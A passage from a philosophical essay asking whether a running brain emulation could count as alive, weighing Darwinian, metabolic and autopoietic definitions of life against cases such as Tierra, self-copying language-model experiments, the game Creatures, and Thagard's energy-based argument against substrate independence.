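Benner's own chemistry gives some support to the case for software. He argues that a genetic molecule must be able to change its sequence without changing how it behaves physically, because otherwise a mutation could stop it from being copied. Most molecules can't do this. For example, changing a single amino acid can make a protein clump, as in sickle cell anaemia. DNA can do it because the repeating electric charge along its backbone largely determines its physical behaviour, whatever the sequence. A computer file meets the requirement even more easily, because a disk copies any sequence of bytes in the same way. Chemistry may be needed for other things, but software can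 store and pass on heritable variation without it.

Hinrichs and colleagues offer a different reason to exclude software. They think that life can do without carbon chemistry but not without a continuous flow of energy that holds the living thing together. Without its flow of ions, the dusty plasma falls apart, whereas anyone can pause a simulation and resume it later. They also propose a measure of how far a system's order depends on its energy supply,

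$$R_{\text{info}} = h_{\text{passive}} - h_{\text{driven}},$$

where $h$ is the rate at which the system's state becomes unpredictable, first without the energy supply and then with it. A crystal or a hard disk scores about zero, because it keeps its order without power.

This argument is better than pointing to the word "chemical", but it may not exclude every part of a computer. A server's working memory stores bits as electric charges that leak away unless circuits refresh them many times a second. While the emulation runs, some of its state therefore depends on power much as the plasma does, and only the copy on disk lasts without it. Hinrichs and colleagues also set self-maintenance to zero for self-replicating programs instead of measuring it. When they tried their measures on a self-maintaining pattern and on one driven from outside, two of the three gave the opposite of the predicted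 result and the third barely separated the patterns. They claim no measured difference in self-maintenance, so their case against software currently rests on theory.

Joyce's definition also requires life to be "self-sustained". Benner takes this to mean that a living thing may eat but can't depend on an intelligent being, such as a gardener or keeper, to provide for it. The emulation fails this test because it depends on technicians, but the domestic silk moth also fails, because it can't survive without people. Hintze replies that no organism sustains itself unaided, since humans need amino acids that they can't make and viruses need a host. That answers a demand for complete self-sufficiency but not Benner's narrower requirement, to which the silk moth is a better counterexample.

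### Mules, rabbits and single emulations

Even with the word "chemical" removed, evolution is an odd test for an individual, because only populations evolve. Koshland told a story about a meeting at which scientists had agreed that the ability to reproduce was the essential feature of life, until somebody objected that one rabbit would then be dead and only a pair would be alive. A sterile mule would fail that test too.

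According to Bedau, defenders usually reply that an organism must be a product of evolution, even if it cannot contribute to further evolution. The mule passes, since it comes from horses and donkeys. If an emulation also passed because its organisation comes from an evolved brain, then a plaster cast of a mule would pass because its shape comes from an evolved animal. To exclude the cast, the defender has to specify how evolution must have produced the thing, and the obvious way is to require biological reproduction, such as growth from a fertilised egg. The emulation would also fail that requirement, because it was made by scanning a brain.

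Another reply splits the definition in two. *The essence of life* proposes that a "life form" is anything capable of Darwinian evolution, while a "living entity" is a self-sustaining chemical system. The mule is then a living entity that can't evolve. Cleland and Chyba object that, without an explanation, this kind of division is only an ad hoc way to protect the definition.

Gánti's "real" criteria apply to individuals: an organism works as a whole, has a metabolism, keeps itself stable, carries information that it uses, and controls its own processes flexibly. His "potential" criteria are growth and reproduction, the ability to evolve, and mortality. Not every individual needs to meet these, but because individuals die, life can only populate a planet and last there if enough of them reproduce. This is a reason to test individuals against the "real" criteria and populations for the ability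 to evolve.

If Gánti is right, a single emulation's inability to evolve doesn't rule out its being alive, just as a mule's doesn't. The emulation works as a whole, uses the information it carries and adjusts its behaviour flexibly. But it doesn't meet the metabolism criterion, and it's unclear what, besides technicians maintaining it, keeps the software stable.

### Tierra and self-copying language models

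If there were many emulations, they would form a population that might be able to evolve. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray tested whether a population of programs can evolve, using a system called Tierra. He wrote a short program that copied itself in a computer's memory, and made the machine introduce occasional errors. Programs competed for memory and processor time, which Ray treated as the counterparts of space and energy. Shorter programs soon evolved that could not copy themselves unaided and used their neighbours' copying instructions, much as a parasite uses its host.

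Bedau reports that Ray considered Tierra literally alive. Ray's view is an example of strong artificial life, the claim that some things that exist only in a computer are alive and don't merely represent life. Bedau notes that this would "radically violate" most people's ordinary concept of life. But Tierra's programs reproduced, inherited variations and left different numbers of offspring, without anybody selecting which ones would succeed. Someone who thinks Darwinian evolution alone is enough for life has to accept Ray's conclusion or find another requirement that Tierra fails.

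Hintze's experiments, from November 2026, repeat the test with language models, which are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. He drops "chemical" from Joyce's definition and asks whether such a model can have offspring that reproduce in turn and inherit variation. Each model's "genome" is a piece of text that serves both as the program that builds and trains a new model and as the text the new model learns to reproduce. A controlled environment runs the program, then prompts the new model to write out a genome for the next generation. Because language models generate text partly at random, they make occasional mistakes, which are the mutations.

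In the simplest version, the models in three successive generations each wrote 20 genomes, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. Every altered copy failed, because nearly any change to a computer program breaks it. So Hintze added comment lines, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. In one comment, the word "ever" changed to "evs.", and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited the change, as did all 20 offspring of one of them. This variation was heritable, but it did not affect survival.

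To look for selection, Hintze started a population of 100 models from an ancestor that was bad at copying itself, with only about 5.5% of its offspring exact. Every model received the same budget of computation $B$. If it used an amount $C$ to build and train itself, and each offspring cost $R$, it could have

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{B-C}{R} \right\rfloor$$

offspring, or none if the budget ran out. With $B = 40$, $R = 1$ and $C = 15.6$ (in trillions of operations), the ancestor could have 24. Nobody scored the models on anything else. Models that copied themselves cheaply and accurately left more working descendants, and after 16 generations the average share of exact copies had risen to 92%. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, and every surviving model in the last generation carried both.

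Hintze concludes that these models meet the Darwinian definition in the way that viruses do, with the controlled environment acting as the host cell. The experiment supports this for the three Darwinian conditions. It can't show that the definition was wrong to include "chemical", since he removed the word before starting. An AI model also wrote the first genome, so the result doesn't show whether such a lineage could begin without a designer. But the definition only concerns what a system is capable of, and Benner considers Craig Venter's bacterium alive even though a laboratory synthesised its DNA.

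Hintze contrasts his models with bus schedules. Planners often improve schedules with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly select the best versions and vary them. A schedule therefore undergoes selection, but it can't replicate itself, and Hintze doesn't count it as alive.

### An exact copy doesn't evolve

The simplest way for a language model to reproduce is to copy the file that stores its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Hintze points out that this produces replication without evolution, because a perfect copy has no new variation for selection to act on. A computer can reduce its error rate to zero, but there is a limit to how accurately organisms can copy their genes, so they can't avoid some variation.

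One of his experiments reached that point on its own. The models in it passed on their weights directly, each by writing a program that copied the weights and changed a few at random. Of the 100 populations with the highest mutation rate, most died out as harmful changes accumulated. But in twelve, a mutation altered the program so that the computer treated the rest of the line that changed the weights as a comment and ignored it, which made later copies exact. The change spread because these models never produced broken offspring, but it ended the population's evolution. If life is defined by the ability to evolve, natural selection had made these populations lifeless, even though they kept replicating.

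The same reasoning applies to the emulated woman. If the operators copied her file a thousand times, file-copying software would correct any errors and the copies would be identical. Without heritable variation, they would fail the Darwinian test. If the operators used worse equipment and the errors stayed in, some copies would work better than others and the population might start to evolve. Whether the copies counted as alive would then depend on how accurately the equipment copied them, which would be strange.

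However, the copies wouldn't stay identical once running. One might learn Portuguese and another become an accountant, and each would store what it learned as changes in its simulated synapses. If somebody then copied the accountant, the new copies would already know accountancy. Children don't inherit their parents' training. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals evolved by it.

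Hintze discusses a similar case, a language model that copies its weights, passes on training material with them, and trains the copy further on that material. He hasn't tested this, but says that such a model would evolve in a Lamarckian rather than Darwinian way and so would be "not life" under the definition, though it might be life of another kind. Benner says that if parents could choose improvements to their children's genes, humans would also begin to evolve in a Lamarckian way and would no longer count as life under the NASA definition. Benner takes this as a reason to start thinking about a better definition.

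Lamarckian inheritance may still pass the test. Hintze's own conditions for Darwinian evolution are reproduction, heritable variation and differences in reproductive success, and none of them restricts the source of the variation. Copied emulations would inherit what earlier copies had learned, and they would differ in reproductive success if employers ordered more copies of the best accountants. Such a population would meet all three conditions. It would fail only if "Darwinian" also requires variation to arise without regard to its usefulness, as Benner assumes when he says that Darwinian evolution doesn't allow "prospective mutation". The bus-schedule objection would still apply if operators did the copying. An emulation with access to its own files could remove that objection by copying itself.

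Copied emulations might well form an evolving population, depending on how people copied and used them. But the original emulation could think and remember in the same way whether or not it had descendants.

### If nobody can define life

Cleland and Chyba think it is premature to search for a definition of life. They compare it to defining water before chemists knew about molecules. People could list water's properties, such as being wet, transparent and good for quenching thirst, but other liquids might share them, and nobody could say which properties were essential. Cleland (2022), in *Why the term ‘life’ is important to research in astrobiology*, adds that alchemists took water to be an indivisible element. They could recognise water but were wrong about what it was. Molecular theory settled the matter, which no analysis of the word "water" could have done. Biology has no comparable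 general theory of living systems.

On this view, the table above is like a list of water's visible properties. An emulation might have most of the features by which people recognise life without being alive, or lack several of them and still be alive. Cleland and Chyba leave open whether life is a natural kind, which is a category whose membership depends on nature rather than human convention. If it isn't, calling an emulation alive would only be a choice about language.

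They also describe how a definition can mislead an investigation. In 1976, the Viking landers tested Martian soil for signs of metabolism. The head of the biology team said that, without other data, scientists would almost certainly have taken one experiment's result as presumptive evidence of life. But another instrument found no organic molecules, which did much to persuade people that the explanation was not biological. It now appears that this instrument could have missed as many as a million bacterial cells per gram of soil. The search had used both a metabolic and a biochemical definition of life, and when the tests based on them gave conflicting results, scientists gave the biochemical one more weight than the instrument's sensitivity justified.

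Machery (2012), in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, is more pessimistic. He thinks the evidence about how people use the everyday concept of life shows that it can't be defined, and that a scientific concept may be definable but there would be no point in defining it. The families of definition give his second claim some support, because Schrödinger, Gánti and Joyce were working on different problems. It isn't clear why a physicist's account of how bodies resist decay should agree with a test for the origin of life.

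Bedau accepts that scientists don't know enough for a final definition of life, but thinks they can propose and test tentative hypotheses. Even false hypotheses can lead to better ones. He thinks life is more like heat, a process that can occur in many materials, than like water. A theory of life might therefore identify a pattern of activity rather than a substance. That would strengthen the case that software could be alive, though Bedau adds that some materials may be unable to support the process.

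Benner agrees with Cleland and Chyba that a definition only has value within a theory, but he thinks Joyce's is still useful in practice. Explorers could look for molecules with the structure that evolution requires, such as a backbone with repeating charges, instead of watching a Martian microbe for years to see whether it evolved. Schoenmakers (2023), in *Scientific progress, normative discussions, and the pragmatic account of definitions of life*, also answers the sceptics by treating definitions as tools for particular purposes. A definition that is good for finding microbes may not be the right one for deciding whether an emulation is alive.

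These replies show that definitions can be useful before anyone agrees on one, but not that any of them classifies an emulation correctly. Someone who accepts Joyce's definition and someone who prefers Gánti's can still agree that the data centre doesn't build its own chips, that the program adapts to its surroundings, and that exact copies don't evolve. If they then disagree about whether the emulation is alive, they may be using the word differently, and more facts about the emulation won't settle that. Otherwise they are guessing at what a future theory of life will treat as important, and a better theory could settle the disagreement.

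Cleland and Chyba expect such a theory to come from making candidate living systems in the laboratory or finding life that began independently of Earth's. An emulation would be a poor substitute for either. It would show whether a human mind could go on thinking in another material, but it wouldn't be an independent example of life, because engineers would have copied its organisation from a human brain, itself a product of evolution on Earth.

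## Does a running emulation metabolise, or only simulate metabolism?

Some definitions of life exclude an emulation because it has no metabolism. A believer in living software could reply that it does, since a running program uses energy and stops without it. The philosopher Margaret Boden considered this reply in the 1990s, when some artificial life researchers were claiming that the creatures in their computers were alive. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, observes that most of life's usual features, such as reproduction and adaptation, can be described in terms of information, which programs handle well. Metabolism is the obvious exception. Boden distinguishes three meanings of the word, and whether software can metabolise depends on which one is used.

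### From needing energy to building a body

In the weakest sense of metabolism, energy dependence, a thing metabolises if it needs energy to exist and persist. The self-copying programs in Thomas Ray's Tierra pass this test, because cutting the power destroys them and their virtual world. Ray and Christopher Langton both cite the computer's need for power to show that virtual creatures are not immaterial. But energy dependence excludes little besides things like a grain of sand. An active volcano also needs energy to exist, as Boden herself says, although she denies that volcanoes metabolise.

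A stronger meaning of metabolism requires an energy allowance. Each creature receives or collects a limited amount of energy, spends it on what it does, and stops when it has run out and can't get more. Boden's example is a pair of small robots, Elmer and Elsie, which the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built around 1950 and called tortoises. They moved about the floor on battery power and stopped periodically to recharge. Many programs imitate such an allowance. In one from 1968, a simulated rat had to choose between looking for warmth and looking for food. But the rat's "energy" was only a number in the program, whereas a tortoise had a real battery that ran down. The tortoises therefore meet the requirement, while virtual creatures don't.

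Biologists mean something stronger by metabolism than an energy allowance, which takes the creature's body for granted. A tortoise used its charge to move, not to replace worn gears. In Boden's strongest sense, an organism metabolises when it uses matter and energy to build and maintain its own body as well as to act. She reasons that an organism can't create matter from nothing, so it has to make new molecules from material it takes in. To stay orderly, it also has to keep exchanging energy with its surroundings. If it could use energy only when it arrived, the first shortage would kill it, so organisms that store some do better. Storing energy means converting it into a substance the organism can keep and later break down, and these processes usually leave waste that it has to remove.

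Virtual creatures and robot tortoises fail this test. An artificial hand fails it too, even if its wearer controls it as easily as a natural one and comes to feel that it is part of the body. Boden says it is not strictly alive, because the wearer's metabolism neither built it nor maintains it. By the same standard, a computer that took over the work of a whole brain would be a prosthesis and would not strictly be alive.

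### On the grid, in a robot, and in a machine that builds itself

The emulated woman in the ordinary data centre needs energy to run. But she has no energy budget of her own, because the machine draws current as it needs it, and she does not maintain her own body, because technicians replace the chips.

Her operators could give her an allowance. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *OpenLife* with six software agents built on language models. Each agent had a fixed monthly budget, which the researchers call its metabolism. Every call to the language model reduced the budget, and they treated running out as death. Early on, the system woke one agent every five minutes, and the agent did nothing but go back to sleep. Dozens of these overnight wake-ups, at a few cents each, used most of its daily budget until the researchers lengthened the interval.

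This budget is closer to a tortoise's battery than the simulated rat's energy was, because each call uses real computing that somebody has to pay for. But when the budget reaches zero, the agents stop because the researchers made that the rule, not because the servers lose power. Masumori and colleagues don't claim to have created artificial life.

If the emulation ran on a computer inside a robot, and she steered the robot to a charging point whenever its battery ran low, the robot would have an energy allowance as real as a tortoise's. It is more natural to say that this allowance belongs to the robot, and that she is the process guiding it, because if it belonged to her, moving her there from the data centre would make her start to metabolise without changing how she thought. Neither she nor the robot would maintain a body, since the battery powers movement and computation but not repair.

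A data centre whose robots made and repaired all its parts would be harder to exclude. *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* (Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez, 2008) describes a cycle that the biologist Stuart Kauffman considers essential to an autonomous system. Energy does useful work only when some structure channels it, as a cylinder channels expanding steam, and building such a structure itself takes work. A cell completes the cycle because its work builds the structures it needs to keep working. The current in a present-day server does not help make the wires that channel it, whereas in the self-building data centre it would power the robots that make them.

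The cycle would have to include the tools that make the hardware. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen held that organisms must themselves produce all the catalysts they need, which are substances that speed up chemical reactions without being used up. *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure* (2013) tests this requirement in a simple computer model. A data centre that bought its chip-making machines from a supplier would be like a cell that needed regular injections of enzymes.

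Boden's general description of bodily upkeep fits a data centre that made everything, but she adds that upkeep necessarily involves interlocking biochemical processes, though these could be unfamiliar and perhaps not based on carbon. She also cites Eric Drexler's argument that any alien biochemistry would have to resemble ours in some respects, with molecules that drift about and fit together by shape. Chip-making machines instead put material in exact positions. Her later article *Alien life* (2003) states outright that this meaning of metabolism rules out living robots that are not biochemical. Moreno and colleagues are more permissive. They say that no artificial system so far is alive, but that if a truly autonomous one existed, the fact that it was alive would matter more than the fact that it was artificial.

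Even if the data centre did metabolise, the emulated woman might not. One data centre could run a thousand emulations, all depending on a single metabolism. If she directed the repair robots, her thinking would help maintain the data centre, as an animal's brain helps maintain its body by finding food. Otherwise she might depend on the metabolism without contributing to it.

### Self-production and the physical space

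Bodily upkeep resembles autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela's idea of self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that make, transform and destroy components. These components interact in ways that keep regenerating the network, and they mark it off as a distinct unit in the space where they exist. In a cell, enzymes help to make more enzymes and the material of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. Dorin (1996), in *Computer Based Life*, contrasts this with a clock, whose gears turn the hands but don't make gears. A list-sorting program is like the clock because sorting doesn't produce the program's instructions.

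Neither part of the definition mentions matter or chemistry, and Boden notes that it could apply to a business or a whole society. For life, Maturana and Varela therefore add that autopoiesis must take place "in the physical space". A computer model shows why this matters. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, presented a simulation of a minimal system that they said met the conditions for autopoietic organisation, and Milan Zeleny developed the idea in 1977. Boden describes Zeleny's version, in which particles move around a two-dimensional grid according to about twenty rules. The most important reactions are

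$$\text{catalyst} + 2\ \text{substrate} \rightarrow \text{catalyst} + \text{link},$$
$$\text{link} \rightarrow 2\ \text{substrate}.$$

Links join into chains, and a chain can close into a ring around the catalyst. This ring acts as a membrane: substrate particles can pass through it, but catalysts and free links can't get out. When a link in the membrane disintegrates, free links trapped inside can fill the gap, and the catalyst keeps making more from incoming substrate. The model cell therefore makes and repairs its own boundary.

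On the grid, the membrane holds the catalyst in because the rules don't allow the catalyst to cross it. In the computer, the catalyst is a pattern of electric charges, and a factory-made memory chip holds those charges in place, not the simulated membrane. The model cell therefore produces itself in the space of the grid but produces no physical components. Neither Zeleny nor Maturana and Varela considered it alive.

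Dorin adds that a program stays the same when an operator moves its instructions to different parts of the memory, whereas scattering the parts of a cell would kill it. He also asks whether special hardware would help, using the example of John Conway's Game of Life, in which squares on a grid switch on or off according to the state of their neighbours. One pattern, a row of three lit squares, turns through ninety degrees at every step and so keeps remaking itself. Dorin imagines building the grid out of real switches, one for each square. The pattern would still not be autopoietic in physical space, because the manufacturer would have made the switches and laid the wires. An emulation on a purpose-built chip with a separate circuit for every neuron would fail for the same reason.

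Dorin overstates the difference when he says that the parts of a program have no causal connection with one another. When one stored value changes another in a running program, electrical charges in one place alter charges elsewhere. The simulated cell therefore involves many physical causes and effects, but none of them produces any hardware.

Autopoiesis and Boden's bodily upkeep both exclude software, but they differ in what they treat as basic. For Maturana and Varela, the basic fact is that the system makes its own boundary, and energy use is only part of how a physical system does this. They would not count a self-sustaining set of reactions in a test tube as autopoietic, because the glass contains it. For Boden, budgeting energy is central. The two accounts also differ on whether a living thing could survive an interruption, which affects what switching off an emulation would mean.

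The self-building data centre might satisfy one concept but not the other. If contractors had built its walls, it would be like the reactions in the test tube, even if its robots made everything inside. But Chrystopher Nehaniv and a colleague use a three-dimensional computer model of a self-producing system to question whether a spatial boundary is strictly necessary.

### A simulated body with simulated glucose

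The emulated woman's program could include much more than her neurons. Engineers might add a whole simulated body, whose cells would take glucose from the blood, break it down, and use the products to make proteins and membranes, all in simulation. The simulation could include every reaction known to biochemists. She would then have something like bodily upkeep inside the program.

The 1990s computer game *Creatures* has a crude version of this. Players look after small furry animals called norns, each with a simulated brain that starts with 1,000 neurons and 5,000 connections. A norn's body contains up to 255 simulated chemicals at different concentrations, and reactions among them imitate the use of glucose, the effects of poisons and the production of antibodies. The norns eat, get hungry, fall ill, breed and die, and some players mourned them. The main designer, Steve Grand, regarded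 them as primitive forms of life.

Boden disagrees. She writes that a norn is "a simulation, not a realization", because there is no real glucose or metabolism. A realisation is an actual instance of a process rather than a representation of it. By the same reasoning, a simulated storm makes nothing wet. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad says that virtual organisms are no more alive than "a virtual furnace is hot".

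A simulated process can also be a real instance of that process. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really does multiply 17 by 23 to get 391. Boden herself says that words like "eat" and "hungry" strictly need inverted commas when they describe norns, but that "learn" does not, because norns really do change their behaviour as a result of what has happened to them.

Anything that can represent numbers can multiply them, including beads, gears and simulated gears. Rain requires actual water to fall, so simulated rain is not rain. Metabolism is like rain, because it requires turning actual matter and energy into a body. An energy budget is a mixed case. A program can really calculate how to spend energy, but the energy itself is real only if something like a battery supplies it.

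A neuron gains energy by breaking down glucose, whereas a computer uses energy to calculate what the breakdown would do and gains none from it. The emulation therefore depends on the data centre's electricity, not on simulated food. If the woman's simulated body starved, the data centre could keep running and calculate the decay of her simulated corpse, but if the power failed, she would stop at once, however well fed she was in the simulation.

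A defender could reply that the simulated glucose has real effects. If the engineers had made her simulated neurons depend on it, she would think less clearly when it ran low, and charges in the computer's memory would have caused this. If her thinking is real, as functionalists believe, then the simulated metabolism helps to sustain something real. This is a better reply than pointing out that the server uses electricity, and it shows that metabolism could have a real function in an emulation. But the engineers wrote this dependence into the program, and they could delete it and leave her neurons firing exactly as before, whereas no one can edit a living neuron so that it doesn't need fuel. Her simulated metabolism also doesn't build or repair any part of the machine that her thinking depends on.

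Dorin suggests a separate category, "Virtual Life", for programs that are autopoietic within their own virtual space. Tierra's programs would not qualify, because each one stays the same throughout its existence and doesn't make its own parts. An emulation with a complete simulated body might qualify. Dorin doesn't count virtual life as a kind of life, and he supports this with the example of a whirlwind, which he considers autopoietic and physical but not alive, because its processes don't make molecules. So some kinds of autopoiesis are not enough for life, even in the physical space. A drawback of the example is that it assumes life has to be chemical.

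### What in the computer would be alive?

Langton's case for strong artificial life starts from the claim that any definition broad enough to cover all known biological life will also cover some computer processes, which we will then have to accept as alive. He hoped that researchers would build models so lifelike that they would stop being models and become "examples of life themselves".

Langton's claim about definitions is false if physical autopoiesis is an acceptable definition, because it covers every known cell and no existing program. Langton could object that the word "physical" excludes programs unfairly, but that objection relies on his view that only organisation matters. The argument from definitions would then give no new reason to accept that view.

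In *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, Olson (1997) asks the more basic question of which thing is supposed to be alive. The screen only displays the creature that someone might point to. He considers four candidates, and each raises the same problem for an emulation.

One candidate for the living thing is the pattern of information, such as the program considered apart from any copy of it. But a pattern can't change, whereas living things grow, feed and die. Altering a copy of a program leaves the program itself as it was. Olson compares calling a program alive to calling the elephant species, rather than individual elephants, a living thing. An elephant also has a pattern, but the animal is what weighs five tons and eats.

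Another candidate for the living thing is the process running in the machine. Olson points out that an elephant's metabolism is also a process, and at least as complex. If such processes are alive, then the elephant and its metabolism are two living things, where we thought there was only one. This is a problem for anyone who calls a running emulation alive, but an emulation could still be a thinking process without being an organism.

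Olson finds a third candidate the most defensible, though it is strange. The living thing would be a physical object made of the metal and silicon the program is using. It would have a size and a weight, and when the program stopped it would die and leave "a wiry corpse". He suggests that electrical activity of the right complexity might unite those atoms into one living thing, as chemical activity unites the atoms of a bacterium.

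This would be an odd result for an emulation, because if the operators moved the woman to another server, one piece of hardware would die and another would come to life, and she might not notice. The comparison with the bacterium is also weak on the most important point, since a bacterium's chemistry replaces its atoms and builds the structure that holds them, while the current in a chip leaves the silicon in place.

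Finally, the living thing might inhabit a virtual world with its own laws. The physicist Steen Rasmussen wrote that an artificial organism must perceive a reality that is as real for it as ours is for us. On this view the simulated storm makes things wet and the simulated glucose feeds someone, but only in that world. Olson replies that we don't think Tolkien created a planet with real goblins by writing *The Hobbit*. A program describes its world in much more detail than a novel does, and can compute what would happen in cases its author never considered, but the extra detail doesn't make the description true of anything.

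The comparison with fiction works well against the simulated rain and glucose, which have no effects beyond those of the machine's own workings, but less well against an emulated mind. A novel doesn't carry out any of Sherlock Holmes's reasoning, whereas a running emulation would carry out steps that correspond to those in a person's brain. Olson's argument concerns organisms, not minds, so it doesn't settle whether these steps amount to thinking.

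### Who is begging the question?

Boden considers the objection that metabolism might be dropped from the list of life's features. The list has changed before. Many biologists have added evolution, and Langton proposed that all living things fall within a narrow range on a numerical measure of order. Boden replies that evolution has a claim to be on the list because it explains so much, and that advances in biochemistry have made metabolism look more important. She argues that the only reason to drop metabolism, or to weaken it to energy dependence, is a prior belief that life is an abstract pattern, and that an argument for living software begs the question if it assumes this.

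The charge is fair against anyone who loosens the definition only so that programs will meet it. The belief has little independent support. In the survey *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, Rennard (2004) describes rapid progress in the field but admits that computationalism, on which strong artificial life depends, "remains a matter of faith".

Boden is open to a similar charge. She concludes that metabolism is a necessary feature of "self-organizing bodily creatures", which Langton could accept, since his virtual creatures don't have bodies. To exclude them, she also needs the premise that living things must have bodies, which Langton denies. Her insistence on *bio*chemistry also goes further than her argument supports. Her argument shows that a self-maintaining body has to take in material, resist decay, store energy and get rid of waste. A self-building data centre would have to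 do these things too, but the argument doesn't show that it would need biological molecules to do them. Requiring biochemistry therefore begs the question against such a machine, and it isn't needed to exclude an ordinary emulation, which has no physical upkeep.

In *Metabolism and the problem of its universalization*, Bergareche and Ruiz-Mirazo (1999) define metabolism without naming any chemicals. They start with a system whose components produce one another. Physically making those components requires flows of energy, and something has to control the flows. They propose that metabolism is the system's continual maintenance of those controls. In a cell, for example, an enzyme controls a reaction that supplies energy or material, and the cell uses the supply to make more enzymes. The definition would allow any material that could do the same.

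Bergareche and Ruiz-Mirazo argue that present "computational metabolisms" necessarily differ from real ones because they involve different causal relations. In the emulated woman's simulated body, a simulated enzyme controls how one number in the program changes another. The energy for these changes flows through transistors, which the simulated enzyme does nothing to maintain. Her program therefore lacks the causal relations needed for a metabolism, whatever material the computer is made of.

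Defenders of strong artificial life might object that the definition still requires something physical, but Langton and Ray themselves cited the computer's electricity to show that their creatures were not immaterial. Since they relied on the flow of energy through the hardware, they can't easily refuse to discuss what controls that flow and what maintains the controls. The definition is still only a proposal, and Lauber, Flamm and Ruiz Mirazo (2021) write in *Minimal metabolism* that there has not been much theoretical discussion of what constitutes a metabolism.

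### A program that is said to produce itself

A recent paper claims that a program can be autopoietic after all. Connor and Defant (2026), in *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis*, describe a system called Minary, which combines the judgements of several "perspectives", much as a panel combines the scores of its judges. At each step, every perspective responds to the same randomly chosen signals. Its response also depends on a fixed set of numbers, its competencies, and on corrections that it has accumulated so far. If $R_i$ is the average response of perspective $i$ and $\bar{R}$ is the average over all the perspectives, the program updates the corrections using

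$$d_i = \bar{R} - R_i.$$

The outside signals raise or lower every $R_i$ by the same amount, so they cancel out of $d_i$. Connor and Defant prove that the corrections settle into a stable statistical pattern. Since the signals don't affect how the corrections change, Connor and Defant conclude that the system's internal dynamics produce the corrections, and that the system therefore produces itself.

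The mathematics doesn't support so much. A teacher who subtracts the class average from every mark also cancels out how hard the exam was, if it affected everyone equally, but the mark sheet doesn't produce itself. The same theorem shows that the average values of the corrections depend on the competencies, which come from outside the process. So does the rule for updating them. Minary maintains a set of numbers, but it makes neither the perspectives nor the rule. (A company called Autopoetic supported the work, and a patent is pending.)

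Connor and Defant expect the objection that updating numbers is not like making proteins. They answer that a program's components are its states, and that it would be wrong to require a program to produce its code or hardware, because this would rule out computational autopoiesis by definition. It may be right to rule it out, just as it is right to say that simulated rain can't make people wet because it contains no water. They also say that no running process produces its own substrate. This is true of today's programs, but a program that controlled the robots in a self-building data centre would help to make the chips it ran on.

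## Can thought be moved to hardware with a different energy supply?

Functionalists can accept that an emulation has no metabolism and still say that it thinks, because they define thinking by its causal role. Thagard (2022) argues in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* that energy matters to thinking as well as to staying alive. If he is right, the engineers who copied the emulated woman's neurons may have left out the chemistry that her thinking needed for energy.

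### Thagard's argument

Thagard reasons in four steps:

1. Processing information in the physical world depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on the material that supplies and uses it.
3. So processing information depends on material.
4. So substrate independence is false.

Thagard thinks philosophers overlooked energy because they modelled the mind on the Turing machine, a device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. It needs no power because it exists only in mathematics. A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and neurons die when a stroke cuts off their blood supply. He also cites the theory that cooking made large human brains possible. Cooked food is easier to digest, so early humans could feed more neurons without spending more hours looking for food.

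His main evidence for the link between energy and material is neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons. A conventional processor is constantly active and moves data over relatively long wires. On a neuromorphic chip, most signals pass between neighbouring artificial neurons, which send a pulse only when they have something to transmit. In early tests, these chips used less energy than conventional ones for the same task. The arrangement of the hardware therefore affects how much computing it can do per joule.

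Thagard says that the argument isn't strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry over from one link of a chain to the next. He uses "A depends on B" to mean that changes in B cause important changes in A. He claims that substrate independence fails in important real cases, not that it is always false.

He still concludes that uploading, which would convert neurons and synapses into computational equivalents, will not reproduce mechanisms that depend on glucose. He calls it "mere faith" to expect human-like consciousness to survive the transfer.

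### What "depends" can prove

Thagard is right to worry about the chain of dependence, because one thing can depend on a second, and the second on a third, without the first depending on the third. The temperature in a house depends on the boiler, and how hard the boiler works depends on the weather, but with a good thermostat the indoor temperature doesn't depend on the weather. A laptop's power circuits similarly adjust to the available supply, so the processor receives nearly the same voltage from the battery as from the mains, and a spreadsheet gives the same totals on either.

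If the chain holds and information processing does depend on material in Thagard's sense, then changing the material causes important changes, such as in speed, heat and cost. Substrate independence allows for such changes. Poczobut (2024), in *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?* ("Is consciousness independent of its substrate?"), discusses the version defended by the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark says that computation always needs some matter, but that any matter will do if it can form logic gates, networks of neurons or other parts capable of general computation. He compares computation to waves, which obey the same equation in many materials, though their speed varies with the material.

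Poczobut replies to Thagard along these lines. Defenders of substrate independence already agree that a thinking system needs energy, and they can agree that some materials can't supply or use enough of it. A mind can depend on its material in some respects and be independent of it in others. He adds that energy itself comes in many forms, which different systems can use, and that needing energy doesn't explain what consciousness is. (He also points out that some neuroscientists, such as Stanislas Dehaene, see no barrier in principle to artificial consciousness. That shows that the view is respectable, but it isn't an argument for it.)

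A comment on *Against functionalism*, an online dialogue, points out that a steel wing and a bird's wing both produce lift, despite very different energy requirements. A large difference in energy use therefore doesn't *by itself* show that two things have different functions, though the example doesn't show that thinking is like lift. Unlike a steel wing, a bird's wing also folds, heals and feels the air, so the comparison depends on which functions someone wants to copy.

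Thagard has another reason for doubting that uploading would preserve consciousness. The mechanisms that scientists have proposed for consciousness all use a lot of energy, so he says they might depend on the particular kind of energy that brains use. But a process can need a lot of energy without needing a particular kind. A foundry, for example, can melt iron with burning coke or with electricity. Aluminium smelting is different, because the electric current itself separates the metal from its ore, which heat from coal could not do in that process. To show that thought depends on its energy source in this way, Thagard would have to say what glucose does for thought besides supplying energy.

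Glucose doesn't seem to be essential even in a living brain. During a long fast, the liver turns fat into molecules called ketone bodies, which can replace more than half of the brain's usual glucose. Fasting people still think and feel. Thagard could reply that neurons use both fuels to make ATP, which powers the cell, and that ATP chemistry is what matters.

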